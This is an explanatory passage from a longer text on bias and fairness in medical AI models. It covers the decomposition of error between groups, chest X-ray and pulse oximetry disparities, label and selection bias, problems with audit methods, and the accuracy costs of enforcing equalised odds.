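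More data of the same kind reduces variance. It can also reduce bias if the new patients come from a group that was underrepresented in the training data. It can't correct the bias of a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, and it never affects irreducible error. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a model that predicted income from American census data. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates between men and women shrank by 40 per cent. By extrapolating the trend, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates.

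The gap in error between two groups is the sum of the gaps in the three terms. Chen and colleagues concluded from this that if the irreducible errors differ, no model can have equal expected error in both groups unless it receives additional information or takes on extra bias or variance. In the example, a model could raise group C's squared error to 0.21 without benefiting patients in group D. It would do this by giving patients with a 90 per cent risk a score of about 55 per cent, and patients with a 10 per cent risk a score of about 45 per cent.

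### Too few patients or a harder task?

Training usually minimises the average error over all patients, so the largest group influences the model most. This does no harm if the measurements relate to the disease in the same way in every group. If the relationship differs, an inflexible model will fit the majority and make systematic errors for everyone else. A flexible model could learn both relationships, but it may have too few examples from the smaller group to do so reliably.

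In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) showed the effect of under-representation in chest X-rays. They trained neural networks to recognise 14 conditions, using a public collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the training data, and the male and female sets had the same number of images of each condition, so differences in base rates could not explain the results. Models did worse on the sex that was missing from their training data. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the minority sex, average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. Models trained on balanced data did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone.

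This is good evidence that under-representation matters and that developers can remedy it. But Petersen and colleagues also noticed in the same results that, for some conditions, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural thickening, even the models trained only on women did worse on women than on men. Under-representation cannot explain this, since the training data contained no men. The researchers suggested that the task might be intrinsically harder in women, perhaps because breast tissue obscures part of the lungs.

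The suggestion was plausible, as radiologists have the same difficulty, but later experiments by a team that included two of its proponents, Petersen and Feragen, count against it. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) cropped the lower two-fifths of each X-ray to remove the breasts, and the gap remained. They also found that pneumothorax models performed better on men in the NIH images but better on women in CheXpert, another large public collection. Women's anatomy does not change between datasets, so something about the datasets must have been responsible.

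In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) identified chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, as a likely cause. Models learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model's AUROC was 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. In the NIH data, 50 per cent of men with a pneumothorax had a drain, against 43 per cent of women, which makes men's cases easier to detect. In CheXpert, drains were about equally common among men and women with a pneumothorax, but 23 per cent of men without one had a drain, against 15 per cent of women, which makes false alarms more likely in men. These patterns fit the reversal that Weng and colleagues had found. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the CheXpert test images so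 that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUROC was no longer significant.

The drain makes the label more predictable for one sex, but a patient who arrives with an undiagnosed pneumothorax has no drain, so the gap is weak evidence of how hard it is to diagnose such patients. The drain may not explain the gaps for other conditions, and researchers disagree about which sex those gaps favour. Petersen and colleagues saw no condition in Larrazabal and colleagues' results that was clearly harder to detect in men, whereas Olesen and colleagues read the same results as favouring men for some conditions and women for others.

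Other studies confirm that a model's performance for a group does not always rise and fall with the group's share of the training data. Petersen and colleagues describe a study of models that outline the heart in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. A racial group's share of the training data affected how well the models worked for that group, but the share of women had no consistent effect on performance for women. In their own earlier work on detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI, replacing some of the men in the training data with women slightly improved performance for both sexes.

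Surprisingly, men benefit from having fewer men in the training data, possibly because the disease looks much the same in both sexes but the data are noisier for men, so the model learns more from each woman's scan. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023) reports a result that fits this explanation. Brain scans also differ less between the sexes than chest X-rays do, which would make it easier for the model to apply what it learns from one sex to the other.

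Group size is also a poor guide to a model's accuracy in intensive care. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. White patients made up 71 per cent of the sample, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3 per cent. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates, although their death rates were nearly the same (10.9 and 10.3 per cent). *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a different model on records from the same hospital and reported an AUROC of 0.97 for Hispanic patients, 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.89 for white patients and 0.86 for Black patients, the second-largest of these groups. Of the racial differences tested, only the one between white and Black patients was statistically significant, so the high figures for the smallest groups may be partly due to chance.

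None of these studies measured irreducible error directly, because that would require the best possible model, which nobody has. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that researchers often suggest unequal noise as a source of unfairness but usually cannot estimate it. Chen and colleagues discuss approximate methods, but all of them depend on assumptions about the data. A gap that persists as the training set grows is a reason to suspect unequal difficulty, but an unsuitable model or faulty outcome labels could produce the same pattern.

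### Noisier measurements

The clearest medical reason that a prediction is harder for some groups is that the same instrument can work less well on some bodies. Abdominal ultrasound images and recordings of muscle activity through the skin are of lower quality in obese patients. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, add that cancers can be harder to find in dense breasts. If breast density differs between ethnic groups, a mammography model may perform better for some groups than for others, even though ethnicity itself does not affect the image.

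Measurement error alone could produce the difference between groups C and D. Suppose the disease is the same in both groups, but a scanner puts a quarter of group D's patients in the wrong half. Of the 500 patients it places in the high-risk half, 375 have a true risk of 90 per cent and 125 have a true risk of 10 per cent, so their average risk is 70 per cent. A model given only the scan can do no better than give all 500 a score of 70 per cent.

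The best-studied example is the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen saturation of the blood from how much red and infrared light passes through. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models that the National Health Service in England had supplied to covid patients for use at home. They checked 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients against measurements from blood samples, and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer instead of relying on ethnicity. At the same true saturation, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

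The difference is small, but many patients have values close to the thresholds. Official guidance told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94 per cent or less. When the true saturation was 92 per cent or lower, the oximeters read above 94 per cent in 1 to 27 per cent of cases on light skin and 8 to 62 per cent on dark skin, depending on the device. But false alarms were less common on dark skin, so Martin and colleagues reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on darker skin.

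Much of the effect resembles a change of threshold, which trades one kind of error for the other. A model given each patient's skin tone could correct for a predictable shift in the readings, so the shift would not add to the irreducible error. But Martin and colleagues also found that AUROC tended to fall as skin tone darkened, which changing the threshold cannot fix. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025) suggests a reason. In its experiment on live pigs, pigment weakened the red-light signal's response to changes in oxygen, so random error probably hides more of the true change.

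Correcting the readings by race would be cruder. In *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022), oximeters read too high by an average of 2.6 points for Black patients and 1.7 points for all patients. The disparity between races grew as the readings fell, so subtracting a fixed number for each race would correct too much at some levels and too little at others. People of the same race also vary in skin tone.

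Any model that uses these readings has the same problem, and oximeters are used in many other diagnoses. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Scoring based on oxygen readings identified about 20 per cent fewer of the breathing interruptions visible in airflow recordings for Black participants than for white participants. In this case the oximeter can distort both the diagnosis that a model is supposed to predict and the data it uses to predict it.

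### Causes that nobody recorded

A prediction can also be hard because something that affects the disease is missing from the data. Petersen and colleagues give the example of hormone levels, which matter for many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women than in men. When the records don't include them, the same symptoms and test results will usually leave a woman's diagnosis more uncertain than a man's.

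The arithmetic is the same as for a faulty scanner. Suppose a quarter of the patients in group D with an apparent risk of 30 per cent have a hormone level that puts their risk at 90 per cent, and the rest have a risk of 10 per cent. Without a hormone test, the model has to treat them all alike. Chen and colleagues describe noise in general as the effect of unobserved variables.

Old age combines several of these difficulties. Older patients more often have other illnesses, which can cause similar symptoms or change the course of the disease being predicted. The model in *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) predicts how Alzheimer's disease will progress, and it was less precise for older patients. The paper attributes this to their other illnesses, to more varied courses of the disease and to the chance that they will die of something else first. The model's prediction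 intervals were wider for these patients, so a doctor could at least see that the predictions were less certain.

Measurements can also be less reliable in older patients. Roller and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail within 360 days, and its AUROC was 0.96 for younger patients and 0.93 for older ones. This may be because doctors commonly estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and the estimate is less reliable in frail people with little muscle.

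### Is the difficulty really intrinsic?

The difficulty arguably lies in data that reflect earlier decisions about whose bodies to study, though words such as "intrinsic" and "irreducible" suggest that it lies in the patients. If hospitals routinely recorded the missing hormone level in the example, every patient in group D would have a known risk of 10 or 90 per cent, and the group's best possible squared error would fall from 0.21 to 0.09, the same as group C's.

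Pulse oximeters support this objection. According to Martin and colleagues, the current international standard requires manufacturers to test a device on only ten people and sets no requirements for skin tone. The physics does not make the disparity inevitable either. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025) describes a pilot study of a prototype that uses lasers instead of light-emitting diodes, in which readings hardly differed between people with dark and light skin. A better instrument might have been available sooner if more of the early test subjects had had dark skin.

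Poor access to care can also make a prediction easier. Ferrante and Echeveste note that people with poor access tend to reach a doctor later, when the disease is more advanced and easier to see on a scan. A model may then detect it at least as well in this group as in others, although these patients would have been better off with an earlier diagnosis, when the disease is harder to detect.

The objection is right about what the terms mean. Petersen and colleagues define difficulty relative to the measurements a model receives, and they think better measurements could bring performance close to equality in most medical applications. But a developer who has only today's records still faces the limit. No amount of retraining on group D's poor data will bring the group's squared error below 0.21, however unjust the reasons for the poor data. Neglect also doesn't explain all unequal difficulty.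 Even a health service that had always studied older patients carefully would find it hard to predict the course of one disease in a patient who has four diseases.

New standards may reduce the part of the gap that comes from neglect. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance that recommends testing pulse oximeters on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. Martin and colleagues consider this an improvement but doubt that it is strict enough. The draft would accept a difference of 1.5 percentage points between light and dark skin, about the size of the largest they found in the five home devices.

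## What does a measured gap between groups show?

Suppose a hospital tests a model and finds a sensitivity of 90 per cent in one group of patients and 60 per cent in another. The model may fit the second group badly, or it may be the best model anyone could build from the available measurements. The outcomes in the test records could also be wrong, or the records could leave out some patients. Equal results are ambiguous too, because faulty records can hide a real difference.

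In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) found that equal performance is not guaranteed even under the most favourable assumptions: the records are accurate, they represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the model, and the model is the best possible one.

### Four ways in which groups differ

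Under covariate shift, the distribution of measurements differs between groups, but patients with the same measurements have the same risk in every group. Suppose that people with a certain risk factor have a 60 per cent risk of a disease and everyone else has a 10 per cent risk. Groups E and F each contain 1,000 patients, and the risk factor is present in 20 per cent of group E and 60 per cent of group F. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the best model flags everyone with the risk factor. It flags 120 of the 200 ill patients in group E and 360 of the 400 in group F, giving sensitivities of 60 and 90 per cent. The false positive rates are 10 and 40 per cent. The model still treats patients with the same risk alike in both groups, and adding each patient's group as an input would not change its predictions.

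Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it. This was true of groups A and B when the model had equal error rates in both. The error rates stay equal as long as the model is not given the patient's group. A model that is given the group can produce more accurate scores, because an unflagged patient has a higher risk in group B (18 per cent) than in group A (5 per cent). But at a threshold of 10 per cent, it would flag everyone in group B, and the error rates would no longer be equal.

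Under outcome shift, the groups have the same measurements, but the same measurement goes with a different risk in each group, usually because an unrecorded cause is more common in one of them. Under presentation shift, the disease is equally common in both groups but affects the measurements differently. Groups C and D, whose disease was unequally hard to predict, could be an example of either, because the same high-risk reading meant a 90 per cent risk in group C and a 70 per cent risk in group D. This is outcome shift if the reading measures a cause of the disease and presentation shift if it measures an effect, but the numbers alone do not show which. A model that does not know the group would give every patient with this reading a score of 80 per cent, too low for group C and too high for group D.

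The table shows what the best possible model is guaranteed to achieve in each case:

| | What differs between groups | Guaranteed if the model does not know the group | Guaranteed if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Measurements | Calibration within groups | Calibration within groups |
| Outcome shift | Risk at the same measurements | Neither | Calibration within groups |
| Label shift | Base rate | Equal error rates | Calibration within groups |
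| Presentation shift | How the disease affects the measurements | Neither | Calibration within groups |

None of these cases guarantees equal performance on every measure, though it can occur by coincidence. Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once. The differences may be unjust, for example if one group has had worse living conditions, but the best model would still perform unequally.

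### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a "controlled evaluation" to the usual comparison. The auditor chooses something that might explain the gap, such as the patients' measurements, and reweights the whole population until it matches one group in that respect. The auditor then calculates

T = performance in the group − performance in the reweighted population.

If T is zero, the chosen factor accounts for the difference between the group and the population.

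In the example, groups E and F together have 600 ill patients, and the model finds 480 of them, a sensitivity of 80 per cent. Its sensitivity in group E is 60 per cent. In the combined population, 40 per cent of patients have the risk factor, compared with 20 per cent in group E. To match group E, the auditor counts each patient with the risk factor as half a patient and each patient without it as one and a third. Sensitivity in the reweighted population is then 60 per cent, the same as in group E, so T is zero and the risk factor explains the whole gap.

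An auditor can also match patients on outcome or risk score. Matching on the score tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

A serious limit of this method, which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, is that T can be zero even when the model is flawed. Suppose the model had learned the relationship backwards and flagged only patients without the risk factor. Its sensitivity would be 40 per cent in group E and 10 per cent in group F, and T would again be zero. More realistically, a model trained mostly on group E might have learned little about patients with the risk factor, most of whom are in group F. The evaluation would attribute the resulting gap to the risk factor, although a better model could have reduced it. Matching on the score doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gives everyone in a group the same score can also pass that test.

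To check their theory, Pfohl and colleagues simulated each kind of shift, training models on 50,000 artificial patients and testing them on another 20,000. Including each patient's group as an input generally improved the predictions, except under covariate shift. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions even when the scores became more accurate and net benefit rose, so an auditor who looked only at sensitivity could mistake an improvement for a harm.

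Knowing the group also made little difference when it could already be inferred from the other measurements. This is relevant to medical images. Petersen and colleagues point out that a patient's sex is clearly identifiable from a chest X-ray. A model can therefore infer sex from the image even when it is not given as a separate input.

Pfohl and colleagues then used census survey data from California to predict whether people in six racial and ethnic groups earned more than $50,000 a year, and whether those on low incomes had public health insurance. For insurance, knowing a person's group improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other recorded characteristics generally did not explain the gaps in performance. For income, knowing the group helped less, and those characteristics explained more of the gaps. How the same groups differ can therefore depend on the outcome being predicted,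 so an auditor has to repeat the analysis for each outcome.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of this assumes that the records correctly show who is ill. Label bias is a systematic error in recorded outcomes that differs between groups. The best-known example in medicine is an algorithm that predicted costs.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. For its extra-care programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

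Black patients with a score at the 97th percentile averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Their blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia were also worse. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

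The algorithm did not use race. Its developer trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, because sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced greater barriers to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

At the algorithm's median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so the scores were close to calibrated for both groups. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found almost nothing wrong and missed a large inequality in the outcome that mattered.

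Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome to be predicted. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 per cent:

| Outcome the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
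| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each outcome is a defensible choice, and the three models concentrate costs and illness to a fairly similar degree, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last. The developer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try an outcome that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 per cent.

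A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health. People who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the true difference in health may have been larger than the measured one.

Random errors in the records can make a model look less accurate than it is. If a tenth of one group's recorded diagnoses are wrong, a model that is always right will appear only 90 per cent accurate in that group. Petersen and colleagues cite evidence that labelling errors in standard chest X-ray collections are most common for the oldest patients, so some of the models' apparent weakness with these patients may come from the labels. Systematic errors are worse because the model learns them, and if the test records contain the same errors, the test cannot reveal them.

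This may also make label bias seem rarer than it is. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, classified 19 per cent of reported instances of bias as labelling problems and 38 per cent as data representation problems. The review warns that these figures measure how often researchers report each problem, not how much of the disparity it causes.

### Patients missing from the records

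Selection bias arises when the patients in the records differ systematically from the patients a hospital will use the model on. It does little harm to the best possible model if a patient's chance of being in the records depends only on the model's inputs, such as age and group. It is more serious if that chance depends on the outcome.

In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the records contained 80 per cent of the healthy people in both groups, but half of the ill people in the first group and only a quarter in the second. Something similar could happen if ill people in the second group had trouble reaching a hospital. Among recorded people whose true risk was 50 per cent, 38 per cent would be ill in the first group and 24 per cent in the second, and a model that fitted the records perfectly would use those figures as its scores. The model would appear perfectly calibrated in both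 groups when tested on further records from the same source, but it would understate everyone's risk, most of all in the second group.

Patients at a specialist clinic can be unrepresentative in the opposite way, because so many of them have the condition. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* describes a model that under-diagnosed children from marginalised groups and failed some fairness tests. The paper attributes the failures to how common autism was in the sample, so the results might differ in a population where it is less common.

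### The dispute over chest X-rays

Several of these problems arose in a debate over whether chest X-ray models under-diagnose disadvantaged patients. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections with 707,626 images in total. They defined the under-diagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled "no finding", meaning that the image shows no disease.

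In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the under-diagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people who belonged to two of these groups. The same groups had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective under-diagnosis, because noisier predictions would have increased both kinds of error.

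Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in base rates could produce the same pattern. In the CheXpert collection, between 7 and 9 per cent of images of white, Asian and Black women over 40 were labelled "no finding", compared with between 14 and 21 per cent for those under 40. If younger patients are more often healthy, a model with a single threshold will classify more of them as healthy, including more of those who are ill, and will raise fewer false alarms.

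Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. When they instead measured how often a "no finding" result was wrong, the models tended to do better for women and younger patients. The researchers attributed this to differences in prevalence, so it is another example of the conflict between error rates and predictive values.

Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the test labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. If radiologists had missed disease more often in one group, a model that had learned the same mistakes would agree with the labels, and the test would show no gap. A fair model that found the missed disease would appear to be wrong. To interpret the measured gap as under-diagnosis by the model, one has to assume that the test labels are correct. But the training labels came from the same source, so they would be correct too, and the model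 could not have learned the bias from them.

The argument about labels shows that the test was unreliable but does not explain the result. A fair model tested on such labels would seem to raise too many false alarms in the neglected group, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found too few. The argument about base rates is more persuasive because it predicts the direction of the gap. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that neither argument shows the models were fair.

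Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, raised the problem of confounders, which are factors that differ between the groups and also affect the model's performance. Age could be one. Suppose a model misses 30 per cent of ill patients under 40 and 10 per cent of older ones, whatever their insurance. If 60 per cent of ill Medicaid patients are under 40, against 20 per cent of other ill patients, the model will miss 22 per cent of the Medicaid patients and 14 per cent of the others. The gap disappears when the auditor compares patients within each age group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues themselves left out patients with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, because age confounded their results.

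Where patients are treated can also be a confounder. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a model for diabetic eye disease whose sensitivity was 87 per cent in validation but only 60 to 80 per cent in public clinics in northern India, partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer images. If poorer patients mostly attend such clinics, a model will do worse for them even when it works equally well for rich and poor patients photographed with the same camera. Adjusting for the clinic would help identify the cause, but it would also hide a disadvantage that those patients really experience.

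The cause of a gap makes no difference to a patient whose disease the model misses, but the remedy depends on it. Bernhardt and colleagues note that developers can correct for differences in base rates by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, whereas biased labels generally require experts to relabel the images.

The pattern has also appeared in a newer kind of model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that under-diagnosis rates differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, and that groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms. This suggests that the cause lies more in the data or the task than in one type of model, which both sides of the dispute could accept.

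### Too few patients to tell

Even with perfect records, an auditor needs enough patients in each group. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2026), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, looked at 198,823 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital over about eight years. Dividing them by sex, race, age and language produced 270 groups. They calculated that an auditor needs at least 175 patients per group to detect a difference between base rates of 20 and 50 per cent. Every group defined by a single characteristic was large enough, but only about 65 per cent of the groups defined by all four were. For a difference between 40 and 50 per cent, only 20 per cent of the groups defined by all four were large enough, and the share would be lower at a smaller hospital.

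These figures concern base rates. Error rates are harder to compare because sensitivity, for example, depends only on the ill patients, and a group of 175 with a base rate of 20 per cent has just 35 of them. If the model finds 28 of the 35, its measured sensitivity is 80 per cent, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent. Some gaps will also appear by chance. If an auditor tests 270 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 13 will appear to differ even if the model works equally well for all of them.

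A study can find no significant gap between groups because it included too few patients to detect one. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be using opioids months later. Among 8,301 patients at Stanford, it found no significant differences in AUROC between groups. Among 397,150 military veterans, AUROC was lower for Hispanic patients than for others (0.68 versus 0.70), and lower for patients who had used opioids before surgery than for those who had not (0.63 versus 0.68). Both differences were statistically significant. The Stanford sample may have been too small to detect a gap of 0.02, but the veterans were also a different population, with more than twice the rate of prolonged opioid use.

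The veterans' results also show how the choice of groups affects the AUROC. It was 0.70 for all veterans, higher than for either of the groups defined by earlier opioid use. This is probably because earlier use is itself a strong predictor. Ranking previous users above everyone else raises the AUROC for the whole population, but it can't do so within either group, where patients don't differ in whether they used opioids before.

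### Changing only the patient's stated group

Auditors of clinical language models can avoid some of these problems by changing only the patient's stated race, sex or income in a written case description and comparing the model's recommendations. Audits in 2025 and 2026 have often used this design. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a similar experiment on human clinicians, in which two patient profiles differ only in a name that suggests the patient's ethnicity.

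Because the two versions of a case describe the same illness, differences in base rates, age or hospital cannot explain a difference in the answers. Label bias in the test records is not a problem, because the auditor doesn't need to know the correct diagnosis, and neither are small groups, because the auditor can write as many cases as necessary.

But the test may miss much discrimination. Kusner and Loftus warn that few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can underestimate its effects. A language model might respond to a patient's dialect, address or insurance, which stay the same when the auditor changes one word. The test also cannot show whether the recommendations are right. A model passes if it gives everyone the same bad advice. It also passes if it is more accurate about symptoms typical of men than those typical of women,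 as long as changing the stated sex doesn't change its recommendations.

A difference in a model's answers between patient groups can be appropriate. Multiple sclerosis is more common in women, so a good model may reasonably assign it a higher probability when a woman has the same symptoms as a man. Clinicians have to judge which differences are medically justified.

An auditor who changes a patient's stated group to see whether the score changes still needs to compare accuracy between real groups of patients, using outcomes the auditor has reason to trust. The cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not receive the patient's race, so changing the race in a patient's record would have left the score the same, and the algorithm would have passed the test.

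## What happens when equality is forced on a model?

If a hospital finds a gap in a model's performance between patient groups and rules out faulty records as the cause, a developer can try to close the gap by training the model to perform equally across groups or by adjusting the finished model's outputs. The trade-offs depend mainly on whether the change repairs a fault in the model or the model is already close to the best that the measurements allow.

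### Penalties during training

Training normally searches for the model with the lowest average error. A developer who wants equality can add a penalty, so that training minimises

average error + λ × R,

where R measures how far the model is from meeting the chosen criterion, and λ sets how much that matters. With λ at zero, nothing changes. With a large λ, training gives up accuracy to bring R down.

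For equalised odds, a simple penalty R adds up the squared differences between each group's average score and the overall average, first among ill patients and then among healthy ones. Other penalties compare the whole distribution of scores. In adversarial training, a second model is trained to predict each patient's group from the score and the true outcome, and the first model is penalised whenever that prediction is correct.

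The disease was equally common in groups C and D but harder to predict in group D. The best possible scores were 10 and 90 per cent in group C and 30 and 70 per cent in group D, so ill patients averaged 82 per cent in group C and 58 per cent in group D. A very large penalty on average scores changed the scores to 34 and 66 per cent in group C and 18 and 82 per cent in group D. Ill patients then averaged 63 per cent in both groups, and healthy patients 37 per cent.

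Forcing equality makes predictions worse in both groups, because the scores become too moderate in one and too extreme in the other. Squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.15 in group C and from 0.21 to 0.22 in group D. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the model still flags the same patients and misses three times as many ill patients in group D as in group C.

### Separate thresholds and random flags

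A developer can also leave the scores alone and change who gets a flag. The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the model flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everybody. The better the model ranks patients, the higher the curve between those corners. Group C's curve passes through the point where the false positive rate is 10 per cent and sensitivity is 90 per cent, and group D's through the point where the false positive rate is 30 per cent and sensitivity is 70 per cent.

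With a separate threshold for each group, the developer can choose any point on each group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires points with the same sensitivity, which always exist if the scores are finely graded. Equalised odds requires the same false-positive rate as well, so the two curves have to meet at the chosen point. If one group's curve is higher everywhere between the corners, the curves meet only at the corners, where the model is useless because it flags either every patient or none.

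Hardt and colleagues worked around this by making some decisions at random. Flagging some patients at random instead of by their scores can move a group's results to any point between its curve and the diagonal, but never above its curve. The only points both groups can reach are therefore those that lie on or under both curves, and the best of these are on whichever curve is lower. At any given false positive rate, the better-served group ends up with the sensitivity that the worse-served group's curve allows.

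To give group C the same error rates as group D, the computer could use the model's flags for a random half of group C, flag another random quarter regardless of their scores, and leave the remaining quarter unflagged. It would find 350 of the 500 ill patients in group C instead of 450, and false alarms would rise from 50 to 150, with no change for group D.

| Rule | Group C: sensitivity, false positive rate | Group D: sensitivity, false positive rate | Mistakes among all 2,000 patients |
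|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 50% | 90%, 10% | 70%, 30% | 400 |
| Equal sensitivity, with more flags in group D | 90%, 10% | 90%, 77% | 533 |
| Equal sensitivity, with fewer flags in group C | 70%, 8% | 70%, 30% | 489 |
| Equalised odds | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 600 |

(With only two scores per group, the rules for equal sensitivity also need some random flags. With finely graded scores, thresholds alone would do.)

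Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original scores are the best possible, no way of reaching equalised odds from the same data can do better than adjusting those scores, so a cleverer method would not avoid the loss. They expected this loss to push decision-makers to collect better data. That incentive works for a lender, who loses money on bad loans, but in a hospital the patients in group C bear most of the loss until better data arrive.

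### Levelling down in cancer screening

Making group C worse off without helping group D is levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and has a lower sensitivity for Black patients than for white patients.

The developer starts with the Black patients about whom the system is least certain and relabels some of them from "low risk" to "high risk". More of these patients then have unnecessary scans, but the system catches more cancers, and a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. The developer continues until any further change would cause too many false alarms.

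A gap may remain, and the only way left to close it is to reclassify some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 patients of each race will develop cancer. Suppose also that the changes so far have raised sensitivity for Black patients from 60 to 75 per cent, and that sensitivity for white patients is 85 per cent. Lowering sensitivity for white patients to 75 per cent would mean missing ten more cancers in every 1,000 white patients, and it would not help Black patients.

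Few developers would probably choose this deliberately. It happens because a requirement of equal sensitivity does not set a level, and developers usually pick the most accurate model among those that are equal enough. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the prediction is uncertain, and both groups include patients with uncertain predictions. The most accurate equal model therefore tends to raise one group's sensitivity and lower the other's. In the table above, equalising sensitivity by flagging fewer patients in group C causes 489 mistakes, against 533 for flagging more in group D, so a developer seeking the most accuracy would choose the first option, which helps nobody in group D. Requiring a minimum sensitivity for every group would give developers no reason to lower any group's sensitivity.

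Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the tutorial code of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard income and credit data. In both, the gap narrowed because one group's figures rose and the other's fell. Fairness reports often give only the difference between groups, so readers can't see that one group's figures fell.

Their objection applies only when one group's loss is unnecessary for the other's gain. If a clinic can scan only 200 people a month, flagging fewer white patients may free places for Black patients. Supporting or opposing this redistribution requires a different argument.

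### Keeping the scores calibrated

Enforcing equalised odds generally destroys calibration, which a doctor needs to take a score at face value. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) investigated how much equality is possible if scores stay calibrated in each group. They defined the false positive rate as the average score of healthy patients, and the false negative rate as 100 per cent minus the average score of ill patients. When scores are calibrated, the equation of Kleinberg and colleagues links these two rates, so they rise and fall together within a group. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model can equalise at most one error rate, or one weighted sum of the two.

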